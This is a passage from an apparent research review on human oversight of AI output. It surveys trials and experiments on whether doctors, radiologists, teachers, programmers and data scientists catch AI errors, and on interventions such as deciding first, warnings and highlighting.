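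The important difference may therefore be how hard it is to tell good output from bad, not simply whether people have to choose. This would explain all these results, but the interpretation was made after the fact, and the trials also differed in their workers, models and measures of success. A more direct test would give people of different skill the same task and the same mix of suggestions, and vary only how easy the suggestions are to check.

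### Programmers on code they knew well

Checking also takes time, which can outweigh the benefit even for people who choose well. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which evaluates AI models, studied this in a trial in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers did 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most of those who used it chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

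The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24% and afterwards estimated that it had shortened them by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had a strong incentive to find mistakes, because their projects had strict standards and colleagues usually reviewed the code before accepting it. The measured time included responding to those reviews.

Becker and colleagues found evidence that five features of the setting contributed to the slowdown, and they do not claim that it applies to other kinds of programming. The trial shows that expertise alone does not guarantee a gain. Someone who already knows the code may get little from a suggestion and still has to read it. Because the trial had no novices, it leaves open whether AI help widens or narrows the gap between novices and experts.

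METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published these results in February 2026:

| Programmers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original programmers who returned (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
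| New programmers (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The first interval narrowly excludes zero, and the other two include it. METR also considers the new data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some therefore declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One participant did not finish any task for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

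METR thinks these problems probably hid some of the benefit, and that programmers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. This is plausible, but it assumes that people held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most. In the first trial, programmers were wrong even about whether AI had helped them overall.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, newer tools that do much more than suggest the next few lines of code. The study was observational, not a trial, and its authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Engineers who adopted the agents completed about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimated they would have otherwise, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%.

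Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared each engineer's weeks with and without AI agents. Junior engineers and senior managers both had larger percentage gains than mid-level engineers, so the gains did not clearly rise or fall with seniority. Senior engineers should benefit most if an agent's longer and more complicated output is harder to check, and some engineers who answered a survey expected this. One doubted that junior developers, who "don't know what they don't know", could use the agents as effectively.

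The results have other possible explanations. Senior managers probably write less code, so a few extra pull requests are a large percentage increase. New employees would have become more productive anyway as they settled in. Engineers may also have used the agents more in weeks when their tasks were easier. Pull requests also vary in size, and some may contain unnecessarily complicated code that causes trouble later. The study therefore doesn't refute the idea that agents benefit skilled checkers more, but it doesn't support the claim that junior engineers fall behind in output.

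### Output is a poor measure of error-catching

None of these studies recorded each mistake the model made and whether the worker noticed it, so none gives a catch rate. The consultants' misleading case comes closest. If everyone given GPT-4 had consulted it and received a wrong answer, 60% to 71% of them would have resisted it, which would suggest that the ability to reject bad advice was common among these consultants. But some may not have consulted the model or may have got a partly correct analysis, and others may have made their own mistakes, as 15.5% did without AI.

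Counting pull requests has a different problem, because it credits the author with work that someone else has checked. If a junior programmer uses AI to submit twice as much code and a senior colleague finds the errors, the junior's output rises, but the team depends more on the senior's ability to check. Cui and colleagues looked for signs of this at Microsoft. They estimated that reviewers left 23% more comments on each pull request, but the standard error was 28 percentage points, so the true change could be a large increase or a decrease. The researchers could not measure how carefully reviewers had read the code.

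The trials also sorted workers by how well they had done the work before, which is a different skill from spotting a model's mistakes. Writing a good press release or running a profitable shop may require some of the same knowledge, but a mediocre writer may be an excellent proofreader, and the top support workers did not reliably reject weaker replies.

A comparison of two halves of a group, like an average catch rate, cannot show whether checking ability is concentrated in a few people. Otis and colleagues report that results in Kenya shifted across much of each half, not just among a few outliers, which is evidence against the most extreme concentration. But profits depend on more than advice, so the businesses that gained most were not necessarily run by the people best at judging it.

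## Experiments with wrong AI advice: do experts catch more?

Researchers can study checking more directly by giving people wrong AI advice and recording who rejects it. Several teams have done this with doctors, teachers and other professionals, and some have compared people with different amounts of experience.

### Radiologists with more and less experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on follow-up. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

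| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

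When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost identically, so a test with an accurate system would not have shown the difference between them. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the 12 cases wrong. They got five or six right on average, and the inexperienced ones got two or three. The very experienced group had only five people, but the difference is probably real. Rough 95% intervals for the share of these cases each group got right, calculated from the published spread of scores, are 34% to 57% for the very experienced group and 17% to 33% for the moderately experienced one.

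Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have got right on their own. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* includes that comparison for brain scans. Nine readers each examined 20 cases with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Without AI, readers at every level of experience rated 60% to 63% of these cases as unremarkable. With the AI's false alarms, the figure fell to 23% for inexperienced readers and 47% for moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63% for very experienced ones.

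Each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings, but they suggest that the very experienced readers were no better at judging these scans on their own and differed mainly in not being swayed by the AI. Similarly, Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the other two groups to follow a suggested rating that was too high.

When the AI raises a false alarm, the reader can inspect the spot it flagged, but when it misses a problem, nothing directs the reader to it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the typical reader's rate of finding cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed them. The readers also looked at those cases less, like the students in Skitka's simulator who stopped watching the gauges.

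### A flaw that only two specialists noticed

Someone who delegates to an agent has to judge a whole piece of work, rather than one image at a time as radiologists do. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals at a large technology company: five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers. Each had 30 minutes to do a data-science task that the company had once used in hiring, and all of them used GitHub Copilot as an agent, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

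The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Such a model learns from past examples with known answers, called labels. The dataset did not record who had left, a fact stated in the instructions, so participants had to construct a substitute label and be honest about what they could conclude from it.

On its own, the agent made a mistake called label leakage. Suppose it labels anyone who attends few meetings and sends few emails as a "leaver", then trains a model to predict leavers from their meetings and emails. The model only has to learn the agent's own rule. It will be almost perfectly accurate even if none of those people left, so its accuracy isn't evidence that it can predict real departures. In trial runs by Ma and colleagues, the agent's models typically had a reported accuracy of 90% or more.

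Ma and colleagues classed eight of their 20 participants as experts, based on self-reported data-science experience. Fifteen of the 20 got as far as training a model. Eleven of those models contained label leakage, and none of the 11 participants noticed it. Leakage affected four of the six experts who had a model and seven of the nine novices, a small difference.

Only two of the 20 participants noticed the leakage problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were expert data scientists. This fits the idea that specialist knowledge is needed, but the numbers are very small. If expertise made no difference, both would be among the eight experts by chance about 15% of the time, and among the five data scientists about 5% of the time.

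How people worked also mattered. Four participants, all experts, challenged the agent's choices when they reviewed its work, and the two who recognised the problem were among them. Another expert handed the task to three subagents and ran out of time before looking at the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," the participant said. Three of the eight experts scored zero on questions about the data and the model they had just produced.

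Novices had fewer ways to check the agent's work. One read its output carefully but admitted they couldn't "really pick out issues". Two others had the agent, or several agents, check the work. Both finished with complete notebooks (documents that combine code, results and text), but neither found the leakage.

Careful work took more time, and the participants who understood their models best had completed an average of 30% of the required notebook, compared with 76% for the rest. An employer who judged them by how much they finished would have preferred the people who understood less.

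Ma and colleagues also gave participants a flawed plan and a flawed notebook to improve without AI. Seventy per cent objected that an analysis of who adopts a software tool had excluded everyone who did not adopt it. But nobody noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean when the correlations were around −0.005, which is practically zero.

All eight experts missed this error. Interpreting a correlation is basic knowledge for a data scientist, so they probably never compared the sentence with the number. With so few experts, the true catch rate could still be as high as about 30%.

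### Doctors and teachers who followed wrong advice

One common proposal is to train professionals to use AI critically. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate a model's output. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

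Doctors who received only sound AI recommendations named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some flawed ones. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, accuracy on the altered cases must have fallen by about 29 points, to roughly 62%. On that estimate, the flawed advice often misled doctors, but they still diagnosed most of the altered cases correctly.

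The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether AI training helps. The doctors in the comparison group had good AI advice rather than working alone, so some of the fall may reflect the loss of helpful advice as well as any harm from the bad advice.

Doctors might do better if they could see for themselves that the AI was wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with an invented disease and a new drug. In two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each participant saw 60 imaginary patients. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since both groups responded identically.

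| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | True value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug that worked** | | | |
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Physicians' rating of the drug, 0 to 100 | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Drug that did nothing** | | | |
| Patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Physicians' rating of the drug, 0 to 100 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug. The physicians' choices made this harder to see. On average, they withheld the drug from only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so they had few untreated patients in that group to compare. Across both groups, however, the average physician saw about 35 treated patients and 25 untreated ones, enough to cast serious doubt on whether the drug worked.

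The physicians made the same mistakes that Vinas and colleagues had earlier found in members of the public. They could use little of their expertise because the disease was fictional and they had no medical history to consult. The experiments therefore tested whether a medical career makes people better at learning from outcomes in general, and it apparently did not. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors with research training might do better, since most doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to.

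*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers would correct a wrong mark when the evidence was easy to check. Each teacher saw a student's work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed mark was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposed mark was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to a colleague or to an AI system, and asked each teacher for a final mark.

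A teacher who left the harsh mark of 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair mark. Teachers' final marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark when the 5 came from a colleague and 1.58 points when it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50). Teachers deferred nearly as much to a colleague, so most of their failure to correct the mark had nothing to do with AI.

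The AI label made no significant difference to lenient marks. The estimated effect was a reduction of 0.11 points, but the interval, from a reduction of 0.63 to an increase of 0.41, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis did find a significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers take strictness as a sign of ability. As Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." When the mark was lenient, teachers rated the AI much less favourably than a colleague, which seems to have encouraged them to correct it. When it was harsh, perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect.

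The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The teachers gave their opinions of the grader after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. According to the paper, they also rated the AI's ability below a colleague's even in the harsh case, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the AI label increased deference by making the grader seem more able.

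The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The effect was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers and those less comfortable with technology. The intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference. The results are not evidence that teachers who are comfortable with technology are better at checking it.

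### Experts who rejected good advice

People who resist wrong AI advice may also resist correct advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without predictions from a real AI system. The system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. They moved their estimates towards its predictions, but their average accuracy did not improve.

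To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. They used a standard model in which a person's final log odds (the logarithm of the odds that a condition is present) equal b·A + d·H, where H is the log odds from the radiologist's own reading and A is the strength of the AI's evidence. An ideal reasoner sets both b and d to 1 and includes in A only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own information. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, with b smaller than d. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

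For example, suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's output, taken alone, is six times as likely for a patient with the condition as for one without it. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, the new odds would be 6 to 4, or 60%. A radiologist who gave the AI half its proper weight (b = 0.5) would multiply the odds by the square root of six and reach 38%. But if the radiologist's 20% already reflected most of the AI's evidence, and the rest only doubled the odds, the right answer would be 2 to 4, or 33%. Underweighting the AI and ignoring the overlap in evidence nearly cancel out here, but they won't in every case.

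In the experiment, AI predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, or when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the AI was uncertain, or when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent.

These results seem to contradict those of Dratsch and colleagues, whose radiologists followed the AI too often. But people can have low accuracy when the advice is wrong without relying on AI too much overall, just as Moray and Inagaki argued that people can miss a failure without monitoring poorly. The experiments also differed in design. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists probabilities rather than a single rating, and trained them on 50 examples of the AI's output.

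Expertise did not clearly determine who benefited. Agarwal and colleagues report that in a later analysis of their data, neither a radiologist's characteristics nor their performance without AI predicted how AI affected them.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by recognising effort instead of just saying "good job". The AI was right on 16 of every 20 items. The table shows participants' accuracy without AI and when they saw the AI's verdict without an explanation.

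| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| With AI, all items | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| With AI, when the AI was right | 79.4% | 86.6% |
| With AI, when the AI was wrong | 34.0% | 24.5% |

The tutors resisted more of the wrong verdicts but also rejected more of the right ones. Signal-detection sensitivity, calculated from these averages, is about 0.4 for both groups, so the tutors were no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. They needed less evidence to object. Without AI, they also did no better than the non-tutors, so their training had apparently given them more confidence to disagree but no more skill at this task.

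A randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis also suggests that doctors can make too little use of good advice. Physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92% (reviewed in Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*).

### Attitudes to AI

General distrust of AI, like confidence, may make people object more often. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong. They had surveyed 1,230 of the participants about their attitudes to AI a week earlier.

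People with less favourable attitudes to AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. They may have been more willing to reject any figure, which would have improved their accuracy because most of the figures were wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence that sceptics are better at telling correct figures from wrong ones.

The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

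Beck and colleagues also required some participants, whenever they rejected a figure, to type in the right one. These participants rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer correct ones.

Attitudes towards AI did not always predict behaviour. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians who viewed AI more favourably, or who thought this AI was more reliable, were not significantly more influenced by its labels. Ma and colleagues found that participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI were much more confident in their work, but their work was no better or worse.

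Familiarity with AI has a similarly uncertain effect. Beck and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Horowitz and Kahn as evidence that knowledge of AI and task difficulty both influence whether people distrust a system or follow it too readily. Knowing about AI might therefore make someone accept more or less of its output, but neither change would help that person tell a good answer from a bad one.

### How realistic the errors were

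Most of these experiments used far more errors than people would normally meet in a product they had chosen to use.

| Study | Reviewers | Wrong outputs | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 | Researchers |
| Qazi and colleagues | 22 physicians with flawed advice | 3 of 6 | Researchers |
| Vinas and colleagues | 223 physicians | All labels meaningless | Researchers |
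| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | 1 of 1 | Researchers |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | 4 of 7 | Researchers |
| Chen and colleagues | 95 tutors and non-tutors | 4 of 20 | GPT-4 |
| Ma and colleagues | 20 professionals | 11 of 15 | An AI agent |

These catch rates are probably too high because errors were frequent in the experiments. In baggage-screening experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed a much larger share of targets when they were rare.

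Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. In the tutor experiment, where the errors were GPT-4's own, people working without AI misjudged 52% to 54% of the items that GPT-4 got wrong, compared with 22% to 25% of the others. GPT-4 tended to fail on items that people also found hard. Researchers who place errors at random will miss this overlap and overestimate how often a reviewer can correct the model.

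Other features of the experiments could make reviewers look worse than they are. The teachers' only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, and no real student depended on their marks. The physicians treating an invented disease had none of the information they would normally use to question a label. But better incentives might not change much. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for accuracy and saw no consistent improvement, and Agarwal and colleagues found that a similar bonus did not significantly change the effect of AI on radiologists.

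An experiment with a high error rate also cannot show whether AI help is harmful overall. According to Sánchez, the evidence that AI harms doctors' judgement comes from single or otherwise limited studies, which do not establish the size of the harm. The evidence of benefit is stronger in some fields. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and was no more likely to raise a false alarm.

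### Which skill predicts catching errors

Practice at the particular judgement being checked is the best-supported predictor of who catches wrong advice. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about the kind of images they read for a living, and only data scientists recognised label leakage. The physicians' general training did not help them evaluate an unfamiliar drug, and the tutors' training did not help them recognise good praise. Testing whether someone can do the task without AI is a better guide than their job title.

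People who can do a task can still miss an AI's errors in it. The teachers had the answers marked in front of them, and the eight data-science experts could presumably interpret a correlation close to zero. To catch these errors, they had to work out their own answer or compare a claim with its evidence. None of the experiments measured this habit of checking separately from knowledge, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

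The radiologists' results show no sign that any experience group contained a few people who were exceptionally good at catching errors, although with such small groups and only 12 cases, the test could easily miss one. If all 11 inexperienced radiologists had the same 19.8% chance of getting each misleading case right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11.5 points between their scores. The actual figure was 14.0. Luck would produce 12.5 points for the moderately experienced group and 14.4 for the very experienced group, and the actual figures were 11.6 and 9.1.

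The tutors differed from one another by more than luck would explain. Each judged 20 items that the AI had got wrong, four of them without seeing its verdict. On average they were right on 34% of these items, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points, whereas luck alone would produce about 10.6. This implies that their true accuracy on such items varied with a standard deviation of about 13 points, which would put roughly two-thirds of tutors between 21% and 47%. Some of this variation probably comes from how readily they objected rather than how well they judged.

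The ability to catch label leakage seems more concentrated, since only two of 20 people recognised it. The difficulty of an error may therefore determine how few people can catch it. Most people in these experiments could spot swapped digits, about a third could apply an unfamiliar accounting rule, and very few could see that a model was predicting its own label.

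## Trials of ways to make reviewers catch more

Many reviewers miss errors they could have found. Most of the Boston consultants could have solved the business case that misled them, and the Greek teachers could see which of the student's answers were correct. A procedure that made such reviewers use what they know could help an employer catch more errors without hiring better reviewers. But someone who has never heard of label leakage won't recognise it by thinking longer, and needs new information, such as a mark on the suspicious step.

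Training people in advance doesn't seem to be enough, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed flawed advice in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Other remedies take effect while the person is deciding.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they commit to a decision. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative. It is based on the assumption that many mistakes come from quick judgement rather than ignorance.

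*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table combines the results of these three forcing designs, which were similar.

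| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated from the other rows) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy on questions the AI got wrong, but people who never saw the AI's advice still did much better on them. The wrong advice had lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered 19 of those points.

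Forcing made people reject more wrong suggestions without making them equally distrustful of right ones. The share of wrong suggestions they rejected rose from 36% to 52%, while the share of right ones they rejected rose only from about 28% to 33%. Signal-detection sensitivity, calculated from these figures, rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, which is still poor. Part of the gain may have come from people who never clicked the button and so never saw the bad advice.

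Overall accuracy barely changed because the small loss on right suggestions applied to three times as many questions. If the same effects held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about four points. But the loss on right suggestions is a rough estimate and could be due to chance.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) tested forcing with medical staff and an AI that got worse over time. The trial asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Of the rest, 19 were doctors in training and 11 were more experienced.

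Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their own. The other half saw the AI's answer first. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then set its accuracy at 90%, 60%, 50% and 0% in four successive blocks of ten recordings. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

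Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there is also the share of AI errors that people caught. People who saw the AI's answer first caught 65% of the errors, while those who had to decide before seeing it caught 52%, about the rate expected from guessing.

The difference between the two groups in how accuracy changed across the blocks was statistically significant. However, a rough 95% interval for the difference in the last block, calculated from the published spread of scores, runs from 27 points worse with forcing to 2 points better. The trial therefore doesn't firmly show that forcing did harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely in these conditions.

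Participants also rejected some correct advice. In the first block, the AI was wrong on one sound in ten and participants were wrong on almost two, so they must have overruled between 10% and 21% of the AI's correct answers.

The people who decided first classified heart sounds about as accurately on their own at the end as at the beginning, but they became less confident in their initial answers. In the last three blocks, their final answers were less accurate than their initial ones, so they were giving up correct answers after seeing the AI's.

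Deferring to the AI was reasonable if the doctors believed what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, only the AI will be right in 24 and only the doctor in three. Deferring is therefore correct in eight disagreements out of nine. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, the doctor will be right in three disagreements out of four. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's helps only if the doctor also has a reason to prefer their own.

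The number of disagreements could have provided that reason. The same hypothetical doctor would disagree with a 96% accurate AI in about 27% of cases, and in 75% of cases with an AI that was always wrong. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a change, including eight of the 24 who had decided first.

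Early impressions may have made the decline harder to see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they later use it, and these participants began with a block in which the AI was 90% accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect such malfunctions, using tools that monitor many cases at once. Asking doctors to decide before they see the AI's answer could help with detection even if it does not improve their decisions, because it records how often they independently disagree with the AI.

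### Clinicians and laypeople who saw the advice first

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of presentation order on laypeople and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article by the biomedical informatics department at Columbia, the lead author's university.

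The 623 laypeople had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 images, with an AI that was right on ten of them. The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each image, with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. In each group, some participants answered, saw the AI's answer, and then answered again. The others saw the AI's answer before giving their own, then reconsidered and answered again with the AI's hidden. All participants had the same information by the end.

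The order had no detectable effect on final accuracy. Among laypeople the difference was half a point, with a 95% interval of about two points either way. Among physicians it was two points, but the interval ran from nine points in one direction to five in the other, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians decide first, because they found that participants deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first. Among laypeople, the share of "deferential" participants was about eight percentage points higher, not a statistically significant difference. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in the group given written explanations from a language model. But the study divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, about 19 in each, so this rise amounts to three or four people.

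The measure of deference could also mislabel people who don't defer. Xu and colleagues called people deferential if they got some answers right when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a doctor who ignored the AI would get both of two cases wrong about 78% of the time and could still count as deferential.

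The physicians' low starting accuracy also weakens the study's conclusion that they resist bad advice. Wrong AI suggestions had little effect on their accuracy, but it was already too low to fall much. The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students and found that a larger share of them were deferential, which is some evidence that experience helps. But the physicians may simply have known more of the diagnoses.

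The evidence that bad advice harms laypeople is stronger. They were right 69.7% of the time without AI. A wrong AI answer lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points when it came without an explanation and by 21.1 points when it came with one from a language model. When the AI was right, a language model's explanation also produced the largest gain, 13.4 points compared with 8.6 without an explanation. Explanations therefore made laypeople follow the AI more, whether or not it was right.

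In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the researchers suggest that the doctor propose a diagnosis first and the AI then point out other conditions to consider. This might preserve more of the doctor's own judgement than having the AI give a competing diagnosis, but the study did not test it.

### Questions and warnings

Long documents and agents' work often contain many decisions, so a reviewer can't just write down an answer and compare it with the AI's. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked people to question the AI's plan before reviewing the draft based on it. Their experiment had 214 people do AI-assisted writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both.

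The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both questions may not have helped, and may even have been harmful. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so their preferences would have been a poor guide to which question to use.

In the study by Ma and colleagues, asking about assumptions might have drawn participants' attention to the label the agent invented, but they would still have needed to know why the label was a problem.

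Answering an AI's clarifying questions may make people check its response less. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered such questions spent 23% less time reviewing the response than people who had not. They spent less time on both correct and incorrect responses, and consulted the sources about as often. They may have assumed that the AI would meet their requirements because it had asked about them. The shorter reviews do not prove that they missed more errors, but people can be very involved in a task without checking the result carefully.

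A nudge is a gentler intervention that draws attention to a risk but lets people carry on. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that sends each chatbot reply to a second model, by default from a different company. If the second model finds a problem, such as possible fabrication or flattery, a coloured label appears under the reply. Forty-five frequent chatbot users had the extension for two weeks, with the labels hidden in the first week and visible in the second.

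Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of the possible harms of AI, but this did not necessarily change what they did. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers planted no errors, so they did not measure what share of errors participants caught. Participants also earned a bonus for rating the labels, which probably made them pay more attention than ordinary users would.

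The second model flagged 44% of replies in the second week, and people who see warnings that often may soon stop reading them. The warnings could also be wrong. On 100 conversations that the researchers had labelled, the model agreed with them 75% of the time about whether there was a problem. An independent person agreed 71% of the time, so part of the difficulty was deciding what counts as a problem.

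### Highlighting likely errors

Highlighting shows reviewers where to look, so it could help them find errors they would otherwise miss. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes an early test with office workers, a field experiment by the consulting firm Accenture and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the experiment, 140 Accenture research staff had 70 hours to write two executive summaries using ChatGPT output.

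Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* describes a trial that marked AI output in three colours. Orange marked statements that might be false, blue marked information missing from the output, and purple marked text that matched the prompt or other sources. One group saw all three colours, another saw only orange and blue, and a third saw none.

Staff who saw all three colours found more errors and omissions than those who saw none, but took longer. The researchers judged that two colours best balanced accuracy and speed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that some added friction increased accuracy "without significantly increasing the time". This is encouraging, but the tool was developed by Accenture, where Chakraborty is chief responsible AI officer.

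The two-colour version left out the purple marks, which reassured readers instead of warning them. Reassuring marks can make reviewers miss errors. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a language model's answers to maths and reading questions were correct. Those who saw the supporting facts highlighted worked nearly 25% faster and recognised 84% of correct answers, compared with 79% without highlighting. But they did worse on incorrect answers, recognising only 55%, because the highlighting made them more inclined to accept any answer.

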